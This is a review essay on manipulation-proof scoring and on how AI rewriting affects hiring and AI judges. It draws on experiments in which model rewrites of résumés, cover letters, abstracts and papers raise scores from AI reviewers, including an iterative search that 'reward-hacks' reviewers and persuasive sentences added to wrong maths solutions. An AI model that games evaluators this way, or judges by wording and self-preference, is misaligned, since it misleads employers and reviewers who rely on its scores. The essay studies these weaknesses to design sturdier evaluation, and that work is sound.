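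Language models make polishing far more productive than in these examples. If an employer scores a letter and written answers to technical questions, a model can raise both scores in minutes, and no weighting of the two will favour study. A supervised test would give the employer back some influence over how applicants spend their time. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to the letter and 2 to the test, while an hour with a model adds 30 to the letter and nothing to the test. Studying is then the better use of time only if the test counts more than 14 times as much as the letter. In practice, polishing soon stops adding points, so applicants would spend a few minutes on the letter and have the rest of their time free. Little effort is wasted then, but the letter no longer gives applicants a reason to learn statistics.

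### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the scorer knows from the start which activities are useful. Miller and colleagues argue that working this out is the difficult part. They prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causes, which is usually impossible from observed data alone.

The proof uses the method to find out which of two linked variables causes the other. Suppose the software company knows that open-source contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. It uses the method to look for a rule that would raise skill if applicants could change their contributions without effort and every other change took too much effort to be worthwhile. If contributions build skill, such a rule exists and the method has to find one. If skill leads to contributions,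 changing contributions can't raise skill, and the method has to report that it found no rule. The company can repeat this for every linked pair of variables.

The argument assumes that causes don't run in circles and that the unmeasured influences on different variables are independent. It also assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This holds in many standard models but fails if, for example, a feature makes results more variable without raising their average. Applicants must also respond roughly optimally. The argument applies to methods that must work for any costs, including the artificial ones in the proof, so a single employer could still find a good rule by luck. Miller and colleagues don't claim that the problem is unsolvable. An employer can run an experiment, such as paying for a random half of its trainees to take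 a course and comparing the two halves' later work.

Scoring only things that cause quality is neither necessary nor sufficient to encourage real improvement. A good written explanation of a technical problem is a result of skill rather than a cause, but scoring it can still encourage learning if the easiest way to write a good one is to learn the subject. Miller and colleagues show this with an example in which changing a cause and its symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. A language model can make it easier to produce a good explanation without learning the subject than by learning it. The same application question may therefore have encouraged improvement in 2021 and gaming a few years later.

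### Rules that allow for improvement

A scorer that treats every response as gaming may set its standard too high. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies applicants whose responses can make them better qualified. An applicant's probability of being qualified depends on their features. After the applicant responds to the rule, the researchers redraw the label, which records whether the applicant is qualified, using the probability for the new features. With a single feature, the most accurate threshold lies between the one that ignores responses and the one that treats them all as gaming.

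In the earlier 0-to-100 example, applicants could raise their scores by up to 20 points. When those gains were fake, the scorer had to raise its threshold from 60 to 80 to judge everyone correctly. If the gains are real, both thresholds are 100% accurate, but the lower one produces more qualified applicants. With a threshold of 60, everyone who started above 40 becomes or remains qualified, which is 60% of applicants. A threshold of 80 admits only the 40% who were already qualified and gives nobody else a reason to improve.

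Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best anti-gaming rule is never less accurate than the best rule that ignores responses, even when the responses are real improvements. They recommend it to scorers who can't tell how responses affect quality. The example shows a limit of that advice, since a perfectly accurate rule can still discourage people who could have become qualified. In a simulation based on US income data, an anti-gaming classifier led 725 people to improve, with an error rate of 19.5%. The researchers' own method led 2,310 to improve, with an error rate of 6.4%. On law-school data, however, the anti-gaming classifier had an error rate of 30.07%, compared with 5.28% for one that ignored responses. The guarantee applies only to ideal rules, so a classifier trained to approximate one can still do worse.

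The model's central assumption is that the relation between features and quality stays the same when people change their features. This is plausible for coursework or professional training, and Shrivastava and colleagues say the assumption suits substantive credentials better than signals. It is usually false for prose. If 70% of the people who wrote excellent letters in 2021 were good hires, giving everyone an excellent letter would not necessarily make 70% of them good hires.

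### Does rewriting remove noise or a signal?

Whether rewriting helps an employer depends on why better applicants tended to write better. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) distinguishes two explanations. On the clarity view, bad writing hides an applicant's abilities, so help with writing lets employers choose better. On the signalling view, writing is evidence of ability or care, so help removes that evidence and employers are disappointed with some of the people they hire.

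They tested this in a large online labour market in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The platform randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a writing tool while they wrote the profile that serves as their résumé. The tool underlined mistakes and suggested changes to spelling, grammar, word choice and style. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people whose profiles contained some text and passed the platform's checks. Those with the tool made about 5% fewer errors, and they didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay.

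Employers hired 3.09% of the control group within a month and about 3.34% of the group with the tool, an increase of 8%. Workers hired from the group with the tool earned 10% more on average, at $19.01 an hour against $17.25. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to a change in who got hired, because there was little bargaining over pay. Employers' private ratings of the workers, on a ten-point scale, averaged 8.63 for the control group and 8.56 for the group with the tool, a difference well within the margin of error. Hours worked and repeat hiring didn't fall either.

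This is good evidence against a large loss of information, but weaker evidence about the extra people who got jobs because of the tool. They made up only about one in fourteen of the hires in their group, so their ratings barely affect the average. Applying the researchers' formula to the two averages gives the extra hires a rating of about 7.6, a point below the others, but the estimate is so uncertain that they could have been just as good. Wiles and colleagues conclude that it would be surprising if these workers were a standard deviation (2.4 points) worse. The researchers couldn't settle the question for writing jobs, where the signalling view is most plausible. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when every applicant has the tool, since some of the extra hires may have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers.

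There are stronger reasons to doubt that the result carries over to generative rewriting. In the model that Wiles and colleagues use to explain their findings, a capable worker can show their ability by putting effort into a résumé, while a less capable worker can't produce an equally good one even with effort. Help with writing then lets more of the capable workers show their ability. This is a reasonable account of a tool that corrects sentences people have already written, but a generative model can supply the sentences, including a convincing explanation of work the applicant barely understands. The researchers expected more powerful tools to "ruin" writing as a signal, and the abstract of the journal version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* specifies that the assistance was "nongenerative". In addition, human employers read the profiles, and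 they may respond to fluent prose differently from an AI judge.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* offers a way to reconcile the two views, because the effect on accuracy depends on whether AI improves experts' writing more than other people's. Suppose an expert's unaided letter would earn 70 points and a novice's 50. If a model adds 5 points to the expert's letter and 25 to the novice's, both score 75 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds 20 to the expert's and 5 to the novice's, the gap grows from 20 points to 35. Even if AI helps both groups equally on average, it reduces accuracy, because the help varies from person to person and the employer can't see how much each one received.

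The researchers then had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4% to 9% overall, and *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise reports that language models made cover letters less informative. But evaluators judged the expertise of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately when those writers had used ChatGPT, which helped the experts among them more than the non-experts.

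## Manipulation-proof scoring when rewriting is free

In the 0-to-100 example, where applicants could add up to 20 points, a threshold of 80 kept the scorer accurate despite gaming but still gave applicants a reason to game. The scorer would have rejected a qualified applicant who scored 65 without gaming.

A scoring rule is manipulation-proof if no applicant gains by altering an unedited, truthful submission. Write *x* → *y* if an applicant whose truthful submission is *x* has *y* within reach. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, define the property for accept-or-reject rules, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection:

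*x* → *y* implies *f(x)* ≥ *f(y)*

To be manipulation-proof, a scorer in the example that accepts a submission of 80 must also accept everyone who can reach 80, which includes applicants with scores as low as 60. It must then accept everyone who can reach 60, and so on down to 0. Applicants can also freely lower their scores, so it must accept everyone above 80 too. The only manipulation-proof accept-or-reject rules are therefore accepting everyone, which is right 40% of the time, and rejecting everyone, which is right 60% of the time. A threshold of 80 is right every time, even though applicants game it.

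### What free rewriting rules out

Suppose two applicants have written truthful letters *x* and *y*, and each could produce the other's letter at no cost. A scoring rule *f* is then manipulation-proof only if *f(x)* ≥ *f(y)* and *f(y)* ≥ *f(x)*, so it must give both letters the same score. This holds regardless of how the scorer computes its scores or how much data it has. The argument assumes only that applicants want higher scores, that the change is free in both directions, and that the scorer sees nothing but the text.

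If a language model can turn any wording of a set of facts into any other, a manipulation-proof judge must give all of those wordings the same score, so the score can depend only on the facts. An AI judge that gives half a point more to a letter that echoes the advertisement breaks this condition. So does a reviewer that gives marks for clear writing, even if clear writing is part of what the review is meant to reward.

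An applicant who leaves facts out can make ten years of experience look like five, but can't make five look like ten. A manipulation-proof rule can therefore give more credit for more facts, as long as adding a true fact never lowers the score. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this condition can make a rule less accurate, using a college that looks at two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The college would like to accept people who did well on the ACT and never took the SAT, but reject people who did well on the ACT and badly on the SAT. Since anyone in the second group can hide the bad score and look exactly like the first, the most accurate rule, with the example's numbers, rejects both groups.

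The college would have no such problem if everybody took both tests, because it could reject any application with a missing score. Employers can rarely do the same, since a gap in a résumé may be a hidden job or a period without work. Krishnaswamy and colleagues propose, among other methods, a version of logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Their version writes every feature as a positive number and never gives one a negative weight, so applicants can't improve their scores by leaving something out. Zhang and Conitzer report in a companion paper that classifiers designed for withheld data did almost as well on real credit applications as was possible with complete data.

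If applicants can also invent facts and nobody ever checks them, anyone can submit any text, so a manipulation-proof rule has to give everyone the same score. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) proves a version of this for agencies that allocate resources such as housing. An agency has its own records of some facts about each household and takes the household's word for the rest. Without audits, a fixed scoring formula gives nobody a reason to lie only if it ignores everything self-reported. When applicants can invent everything, giving up on manipulation-proofness wouldn't help, because they would all submit the highest-scoring text and still get the same score.

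### Scoring the best version within reach

These arguments show what a manipulation-proof rule can't do. There is also a recipe for building one. Start with any scoring rule *f* and give each submission the best score that *f* awards to anything within its reach:

*f̂(x)* = max { *f(y)* : *x* → *y* }

The recipe works if reach is transitive, meaning that *x* → *y* and *y* → *z* together imply *x* → *z*. If *x* → *y*, then by transitivity every submission reachable from *y* is also reachable from *x*. The maximum for *x* is therefore taken over a set that contains every submission considered for *y*, so *f̂(x)* ≥ *f̂(y)*.

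If an applicant's plain letter would score 6 and its best rewording 8, the new rule gives the plain letter an 8. Truthful applicants get the score they would have got by gaming *f* perfectly, so decisions are the same and nobody has to rewrite anything. A scorer can't search every possible wording, but it can approximate the maximum. In the two-ticket scheme, for example, the employer's own model rewrites each résumé and the employer considers both versions.

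Economists know this idea as the revelation principle. In its usual form, it says that if people can claim to be anyone, whatever a designer can achieve with some set of rules can also be achieved with rules under which telling the truth is best. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the principle still holds if the truth about a person limits what that person can claim, a setting called partial verification. A standard example is arrival times, where someone can pretend to have arrived later than they did but not earlier. For accept-or-reject decisions where everyone wants to be accepted, Zhang and Conitzer show that the principle holds exactly when reach is transitive.

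Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, use three types of applicant to explain what goes wrong otherwise. Each type can pass for the next one up but no higher. In the 0-to-100 example, these could be applicants who start at 50, 70 and 90. The goal is to accept only the last two. If the scorer accepts a 70, the applicant who started at 50 can also get in. If it accepts only a 90, the applicant who started at 70 can reach it and the one who started at 50 can't. The scorer can therefore accept the right applicants only if the one who started at 70 exaggerates.

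Finding the best rule is also much harder without transitivity. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer prove that it is NP-hard even with two possible outcomes that all applicants rank the same way. With transitivity, a fast algorithm finds the split between accepted and rejected submissions that makes the fewest serious mistakes, while never rejecting a submission that an applicant could turn into an accepted one.

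Free rewriting makes reach transitive: an applicant who can get from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z* for nothing can also get from *x* to *z* for nothing. This doesn't hold when changes are costly. If acceptance is worth 2, two changes that cost 1.5 each are separately worthwhile but may not be worthwhile together. The raised threshold works only because weaker applicants find the whole distance too costly. When rewriting is free, a scorer can no longer gain accuracy by making good applicants exaggerate, so it may as well use a manipulation-proof rule.

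### How far the premises hold

Rewriting still takes a few minutes, and that small effort allows small differences in score. In the 0-to-100 example, suppose the effort of adding each point is equivalent to a loss of 0.1 for the applicant. Instead of a threshold, the scorer could use a lottery in which the chance of acceptance rises by 5 percentage points for each point, from zero at 50 to certainty at 70. One more point is then worth 0.1 to the applicant, which only offsets the effort, so nobody gains by adding any. This manipulation-proof rule is right 95% of the time.

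At a price of 0.025 per point, the chance of acceptance can rise by only 1.25 percentage points for each point, and the best such lottery is right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best outright threshold. At 0.01, the best lottery is right 68% of the time, and as the price approaches zero, its accuracy falls gradually towards the 60% that comes from rejecting everyone. However, few employers would want to tell a strong candidate that they had been rejected by lottery.

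Applicants also use different models, so two people who start with the same draft may not be able to reach the same rewrites. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) studies this case, with a scorer that never learns what each person could have submitted. A rule is manipulation-proof for everyone only if it gives *x* and *y* the same score whenever at least one person starting from *x* can reach *y*, so unequal access to models doesn't loosen the condition. If the scorer gives every draft the best score that anyone could reach from it, applicants with weak models or none get the same benefit as the rest. This changes decisions but probably reduces accuracy little, unless having a good model is itself a sign of a good candidate.

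The weakest premise is that nobody checks facts. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, point out that whether one person can pass for another depends on what the decision-maker asks for. An applicant may be able to copy a colleague's account of running a payroll but not produce the colleague's reference from the finance director. The employer therefore has some control over who can pass for whom.

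Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, work out how much checking is enough. In their model, a fake on feature *j* goes undetected with probability 1 − *pⱼ*, and being caught leaves the applicant worse off than acceptance by an amount Δ. Faking doesn't pay if

*pⱼ*Δ ≥ min{cost of honest improvement, value of acceptance} − cost of the fake

In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and Δ is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05Δ = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a 20% chance of detection. If a language model reduced the cost of misreporting to zero, this threshold would rise only to 30%, so checks could still deter lying.

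Estornell and colleagues give a similarly simple condition for a fixed number of places. If a place is worth 1, the fine for a lie is *c*, and the scorer checks *B* of the *k* winners at random, truthfulness is best for everyone when (1 + *c*)*B*/*k* ≥ 1. With ten places and no fine beyond losing the place, the scorer has to check all ten winners. A fine equal to the value of the place cuts that to five, and a fine four times as large cuts it to two. Employers can rarely fine anyone, so they would have to check nearly everyone they mean to hire, but they can ignore the hundreds of applicants they don't.

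Checks sometimes accuse honest people, so more checking isn't always better. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that overall welfare is highest when there is just enough checking to deter gaming. They also find that a firm will prefer rare checks with severe penalties if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild penalties. Checking lets the score depend on facts, which the invariance argument ruled out only where anyone could invent them, but no amount of checking makes wording informative again.

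### Scoring only what can be checked

Owners of web pages now face much the same incentives as job applicants. Search engines that answer in prose cite a few pages, and owners rewrite theirs to be cited. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) proposes a reward for verifiable content. A language model compares the old and new versions of a page and counts the factual claims, figures and named citations that the old version supports and the new one makes more prominent. The page earns credit for each, up to a cap. A rewritten page for earphones earns credit for emphasizing the eight-hour battery life, the sweat resistance and the weight, but none for the phrase "industry-leading".

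The system also gives each page a suspicion score based on how heavily the owner has edited it and how closely it matches known manipulative patterns. It subtracts the credit from this score, and the search engine's model reads the least suspicious pages first. The defence achieved almost nothing without the credit, but simulated page owners exploited the credit when the researchers removed the suspicion score.

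The headline result is an average lead of 12.1 percentage points over the best alternative defence, across three sets of queries and three answering models. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure, called Net, gives a weaker defence a higher score for any given set of rewrites that raise visibility. Net is the sum of the share of the rewritten pages' visibility that the defence removes and the change in visibility from the original pages. If rewriting would multiply visibility by *a* without a defence, and leaves it at *d* times the original with one, Net is (1 − *d*/*a*) + (*d* − 1), or *d*(1 − 1/*a*), which rises with *d* when *a* is above 1. The lead must therefore come mainly from differences in what the owners wrote under each defence. Direct ratings of quality are easier to interpret, and they show a small advantage. On shopping queries, AI graders gave the rewritten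 pages an average of 0.760, against 0.741 under the best alternative, and gave the resulting answers 0.520, against 0.515.

The reward held up fairly well when the simulated owners knew how it worked. Its Net score fell but stayed far above that of a defence without the reward. Outside evidence was a weak point, because a substantial share of invented claims got through when the system checked them against a second page that the attacker had created to support them. Checking against the old version of a page avoids this, but a new page has no old version, so it can earn no credit. Most cover letters have no old version either. An employer could check the letter against the CV, but the applicant also wrote the CV.

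The scheme isn't manipulation-proof, since an owner gains by rewriting to make true facts more prominent. But it encourages owners to present facts more clearly rather than invent them. That may be the more realistic aim for a scorer that can't find the facts in a badly written text by itself.

Another approach changes the question put to the AI judge. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two texts describe the same source, instead of which is better. The answers give an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. In the version they favour, it is

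*I(X;Y)* = ½ Σ |*p(x,y)* − *p(x)p(y)*|

which is zero if the texts are unrelated. To estimate it, they add the share of true pairs that the model recognises to the share of false pairs that it rejects, and subtract 1. A model that gets 80% of the true pairs and 90% of the false ones right gives an estimate of 0.7.

This should resist gaming because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Reworking a text without learning more about the subject cannot increase the information it shares with an independent reference text. Two wordings that can each be turned into the other therefore carry the same information on average, which gives the invariance that a manipulation-proof rule needs. Under attack, Robertson and Koyejo's measure ranked a faithful text above a problematic one 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for ordinary AI judges and 50% for chance. They acknowledge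 that writers could still gain by adding unhelpful material that both texts share.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They rephrased texts, padded them with empty sentences, or made their opinions stronger, weaker, kinder or harsher. These changes significantly raised the scores from four AI judges in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge. They never did so for two measures that ask a model whether texts match. One of these measures splits the reference into separate statements, asks whether the text supports each, and subtracts the support it gives to statements from an unrelated reference. The design made the difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge but not when it answered these narrower questions.

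The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than ε, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε, but the manipulation may itself make the estimate less accurate. The statement-by-statement measure resists gaming, but its scores agreed less with human ratings than the best AI judge's did. The correlations were 0.47 and 0.63 respectively on one set of peer-graded work, and 0.21 and 0.48 on summaries.

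These measures need a reference text that the writer had no part in producing. When two reviewers assess the same paper, each review can serve as the reference for the other, but a job applicant would need something like a former manager's independent account. The measure would still reward informative letters rather than good candidates, because a weak applicant's frank letter might match the manager's account perfectly. An employer could use the measure to test whether a letter is reliable before scoring the facts in it.

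Questions with known answers are simpler to score. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare answers with a correct one, and found that padding and guesswork didn't raise scores and often lowered them. Judges that marked answers only as correct or incorrect were harder to game than those that gave partial credit. Comparison with a known answer suits technical screening questions, although applicants can get the correct answer from a language model unless someone supervises the test.

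Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers people who are paid for written advice, and separates the decision that the advice informs from the evidence that determines the pay. For example, a contractor's proposal to move a company's software to a new system can help the company choose a contractor, but the pay should depend on hidden tests, logs and later audits, which the proposal can't influence. In practice some influence leaks through, for instance if the same AI judge reads the proposal and grades the work. Della Penna measures this leakage as ε, the largest change the proposal can cause in the probabilities of different grades. If the grade can change the pay by at most *L*, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2*L*ε. With up to $100 at stake and honesty worth $10 more than the best lie, a leakage of 3% could remove $6 of that $10 advantage, and 5% could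 remove all of it. Paying more doesn't solve this, because it raises the rewards for honesty and for influencing the grader in the same proportion.

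## How far rewriting moves today's AI judges

A manipulation-proof judge would give every wording of the same facts the same score. Researchers measure how far real AI judges depart from this by changing the wording, trying to keep the facts fixed, and comparing the scores. They have to separate the effect of the wording from the ordinary variation in a model's answers and from any change of substance the rewrite introduces.

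### Résumés with the same facts

Chen and Xiao (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and made five versions of each résumé: plain bullet points, padded text, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and the jumbled layout that text extraction sometimes produces. An automatic check discarded versions that lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill. Six small open models scored each résumé separately. When both candidates in a pair switched from bullet points to another version, which candidate scored higher changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model.

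Those figures overstate how often a weaker candidate overtook a stronger one. A fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, and a tie that became a narrow lead counted as a change. Some changes also corrected a mistake, since even the best model put the stronger candidate first only 78% of the time. But both candidates in every pair got the same kind of rewrite, so no pair would have changed order if rewriting added the same amount to every score. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

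### Do judges prefer their own writing?

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested whether an applicant benefits from using the same model as the employer. Each of nine models wrote a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés. The model then compared its summary with the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one. The researchers subtracted the percentage of times the model chose the human summary from the percentage of times it chose its own. For GPT-4o the gap was 98 points, so it almost never chose the human summary.

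Some of that gap may reflect better writing. Xu, Li and Jiang therefore adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, which left a gap of 67 to 82 points for the larger models. They report this as a bias of 67% to 82%, but it means a model chose its own summary roughly 83% to 91% of the time. The gap was 28 points for Mistral-7B, and the smallest Llama model showed no preference for its own text. When the models polished applicants' own summaries instead of writing new ones, the adjusted gap for the larger models fell to between 47 and 69 points.

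Textual features don't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to compare some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 still tended to choose their own summaries even when the readers had preferred the applicant's. This check was small, with three readers and 30 pairs for each model.

Most of the effect called "self-preference" may be a general preference for model-written prose, since a judge with that preference would also choose its own summary over a human one. In comparisons between models, after the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own by 18 points, and Llama showed little preference either way. On this evidence, an applicant gains much more by using a capable model than by guessing which one the employer uses.

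Xu, Li and Jiang also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the judge. The judge picked four finalists from the ten entries, so an unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. The paper reports that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. The gap was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. But the paper's chart labels these figures as the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If they are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means AI summaries took four times as many places as human ones, 3.2 compared with 0.8.

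The simulation probably exaggerates the effect an employer would see. Each candidate competed against a copy of themselves that differed only in the summary. Real applicants also differ in experience and skills, so the wording of the summary matters less.

Simple changes to the judge reduced the preference. An instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut GPT-4o's adjusted gap from 82 points to 61, and Llama's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut the gaps to 30 and 23. These results measure only the preference, though, and not how well the judges find good candidates. Adding two judges that voted at random would also have reduced the preference.

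### Cover letters with and without the CV

Pagan and colleagues compared letters by eleven writer models and tested what happens when the judge can also see the candidate's CV. Nine AI judges made 414,000 evaluations, including four repeats of every combination. When judges saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below that average.

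When judges saw the CV as well as the letter, most of this difference disappeared, and the largest average advantage of any writer was 0.12 points. GPT-4o-mini's letters went from 0.44 points above average to 0.05 below. The judges also agreed much less about which model had written a candidate's best letter, with a rank correlation of 0.27 instead of 0.63. Letters from the two small local models still scored lowest. Self-preference was modest. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above the average letter, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own. For comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when judges saw only the CV.

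Even a small advantage can change a shortlist when candidates are close. Pagan and colleagues measured this by ranking the 50 candidates for each job by a judge's scores for their CVs. They gave the top 25 letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another, then counted how many of the top group dropped out of the top 25. About 8%, or two candidates in 25, dropped out even when the same model wrote the letters for both groups. The researchers attribute this to noise in the scores, although a letter can also contain information that justifies a change in rank.

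In the worst of 110 pairings, the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. Another 7.3% of the top group, or 1.8 candidates in 25, then lost their places. Such an extreme case is a poor guide to a typical employer's losses. But the figure is an average over nine judges, and for two of them the worst pairing displaced about 3.2 candidates.

In this experiment, the researchers matched CVs to jobs themselves, so nobody had chosen to apply, and a model wrote every letter. The results therefore can't show what happens to applicants who write their own letters. The résumé experiment suggests that those applicants may lose more.

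### Papers revised for AI reviewers

When Hatzel and colleagues had an AI model review unedited papers again, more than half of the scores changed. They then let the model revise each paper over ten rounds, with different limits on what it could change.

| Edits to the paper | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
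| Larger changes neither forbidden nor invited | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including fabrication | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic editing raised scores slightly, by a net fifth of a standard deviation. Rejected papers gained more, with 42% of their scores rising and 19% falling. Allowing the model to fabricate did not raise scores further. The model rarely invented results and mostly added details about methods, which may have contradicted other parts of the paper. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, did all the reviewing and editing in this experiment, so an author without access to the real reviewer could expect a smaller gain.

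Authors can do much better if they test each revision and keep only the successful ones. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built a program that does this for up to eight rounds. It could rewrite the framing and discussion and rephrase the methods, but it couldn't change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. They ran it on more than 500 recent preprints, with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini as reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a point. The average gain ranged from 0.91 points with GPT-5-mini to 1.47 with Sonnet 4.

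The search accounted for most of this. On a subset of the papers, a single rewrite in response to one round of reviews raised scores by only 0.25 to 0.33 points. Changing how a paper presented its contribution also worked better than polishing its sentences. One paper rose from 3 (reject) to 6 (weak accept) without any new experiments. The AI reviewer had first criticised it for using only two datasets. After the revision described them more favourably, the reviewer repeated that description as a strength. This gain was plainly undeserved, though others may be deserved, since a better discussion can help a reader see what a paper contributes.

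Rewriting only the abstract can raise a paper's score from an AI reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rephrased the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them AI-generated, and left the other 96.5% or so of each paper unchanged. They compared eight AI reviews of each paper before the change with eight after. With the best of three rewriting strategies for each paper, about 38% of papers had a statistically significant rise in score. Those papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

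These averages leave out the papers that didn't improve, so the gain an author should expect is smaller. Taking the best of three attempts also favours lucky results. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false success, up to 14% of papers could appear to succeed by chance. One strategy exaggerated the paper's claims, although the most effective one wrote a new abstract from a faithful summary. The effect was also weaker on 20 published journal papers, which were about twice as long. With GPT 5.4 Mini, only one of the 20 improved significantly, which is about what chance would produce.

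### Newer reviewers and smaller effects

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest reviewers in any of these experiments, alongside three smaller models. The study used 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper in twelve ways, each time changing one of six aspects of its rhetoric in a favourable or unfavourable direction. For example, one version made bolder claims of novelty and another made more cautious ones.

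Favourable versions gained an average of 0.16 points on the reviewers' ten-point scale, and unfavourable ones lost 0.14. How a paper presented its evidence mattered most. Putting more emphasis on favourable comparisons added 0.29 points, and putting less on them took off 0.30. Bold claims of novelty raised scores by 0.19 points, while cautious ones lowered scores by 0.35, so an author who is careful not to overclaim may lose more than a confident author gains.

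How much scores changed depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. When each model made all six favourable changes at once, Opus 4.8 raised scores by 0.29 points and GPT-5.5 by only 0.02. A second pass by Opus brought its gain to 0.41, and a third added little. Showing the rewriter a review between passes helped no more than running it twice without one. Sonnet 5's rewrites lowered scores slightly on average, even when they made favourable changes to a single aspect. Reviewers told to be stricter gave scores 1.36 points lower overall but were no less sensitive to rhetoric.

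These effects are much smaller than the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues found, but that doesn't show that newer models are harder to game. GPT-5-mini, a reviewer in both experiments, gave Yang and colleagues' revised papers an extra 0.91 points, compared with 0.47 for Opus's combined rewrites and 0.12 for GPT-5.5's. The papers differed too, but at least some of the gap must come from the method, because only Yang and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring version. A similar search against GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 5 might find larger gains. Li, Wang and colleagues also gave their rewriters considerable freedom. Automatic checks protected items such as citations, equations and code, but only the instructions to the rewriters protected the meaning of the prose.

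Most of the other results come from older judges. The self-preference study used models from 2024, and Yang and colleagues used models from 2025. Pagan and colleagues used judges ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of these experiments directly tested the flagship models released in the autumn of 2026.

### Persuasion in wrong answers

It is often debatable whether a rewritten paper deserves a higher score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using maths solutions that contained deliberate errors. They left the mathematics alone and added openly persuasive sentences, such as flattery of the grader or appeals to authority, rather than hidden instructions. The solutions answered questions from six maths benchmarks, and fourteen models graded them from 0 to 5.

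The largest increase in the main results was 8%, when the average score GPT-3.5-turbo gave on a set of 40 questions rose from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-4o was the most resistant model, but the scores it gave still rose by up to 4.2%. Appeals to consistency with the grader's earlier decisions worked in 22 of 24 comparisons and raised scores more than any other technique. Appeals to pity worked in only seven. Larger models weren't much more resistant, and instructions to guard against persuasion helped only partly.

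All of these graders are now old, and the increases are modest. The starting scores are more worrying. Even without persuasive language, wrong solutions received an average of about 4 out of 5 from GPT-3.5-turbo and about 3.4 from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. A partly correct solution may deserve some credit, but such high marks leave little room to tell good work from bad.

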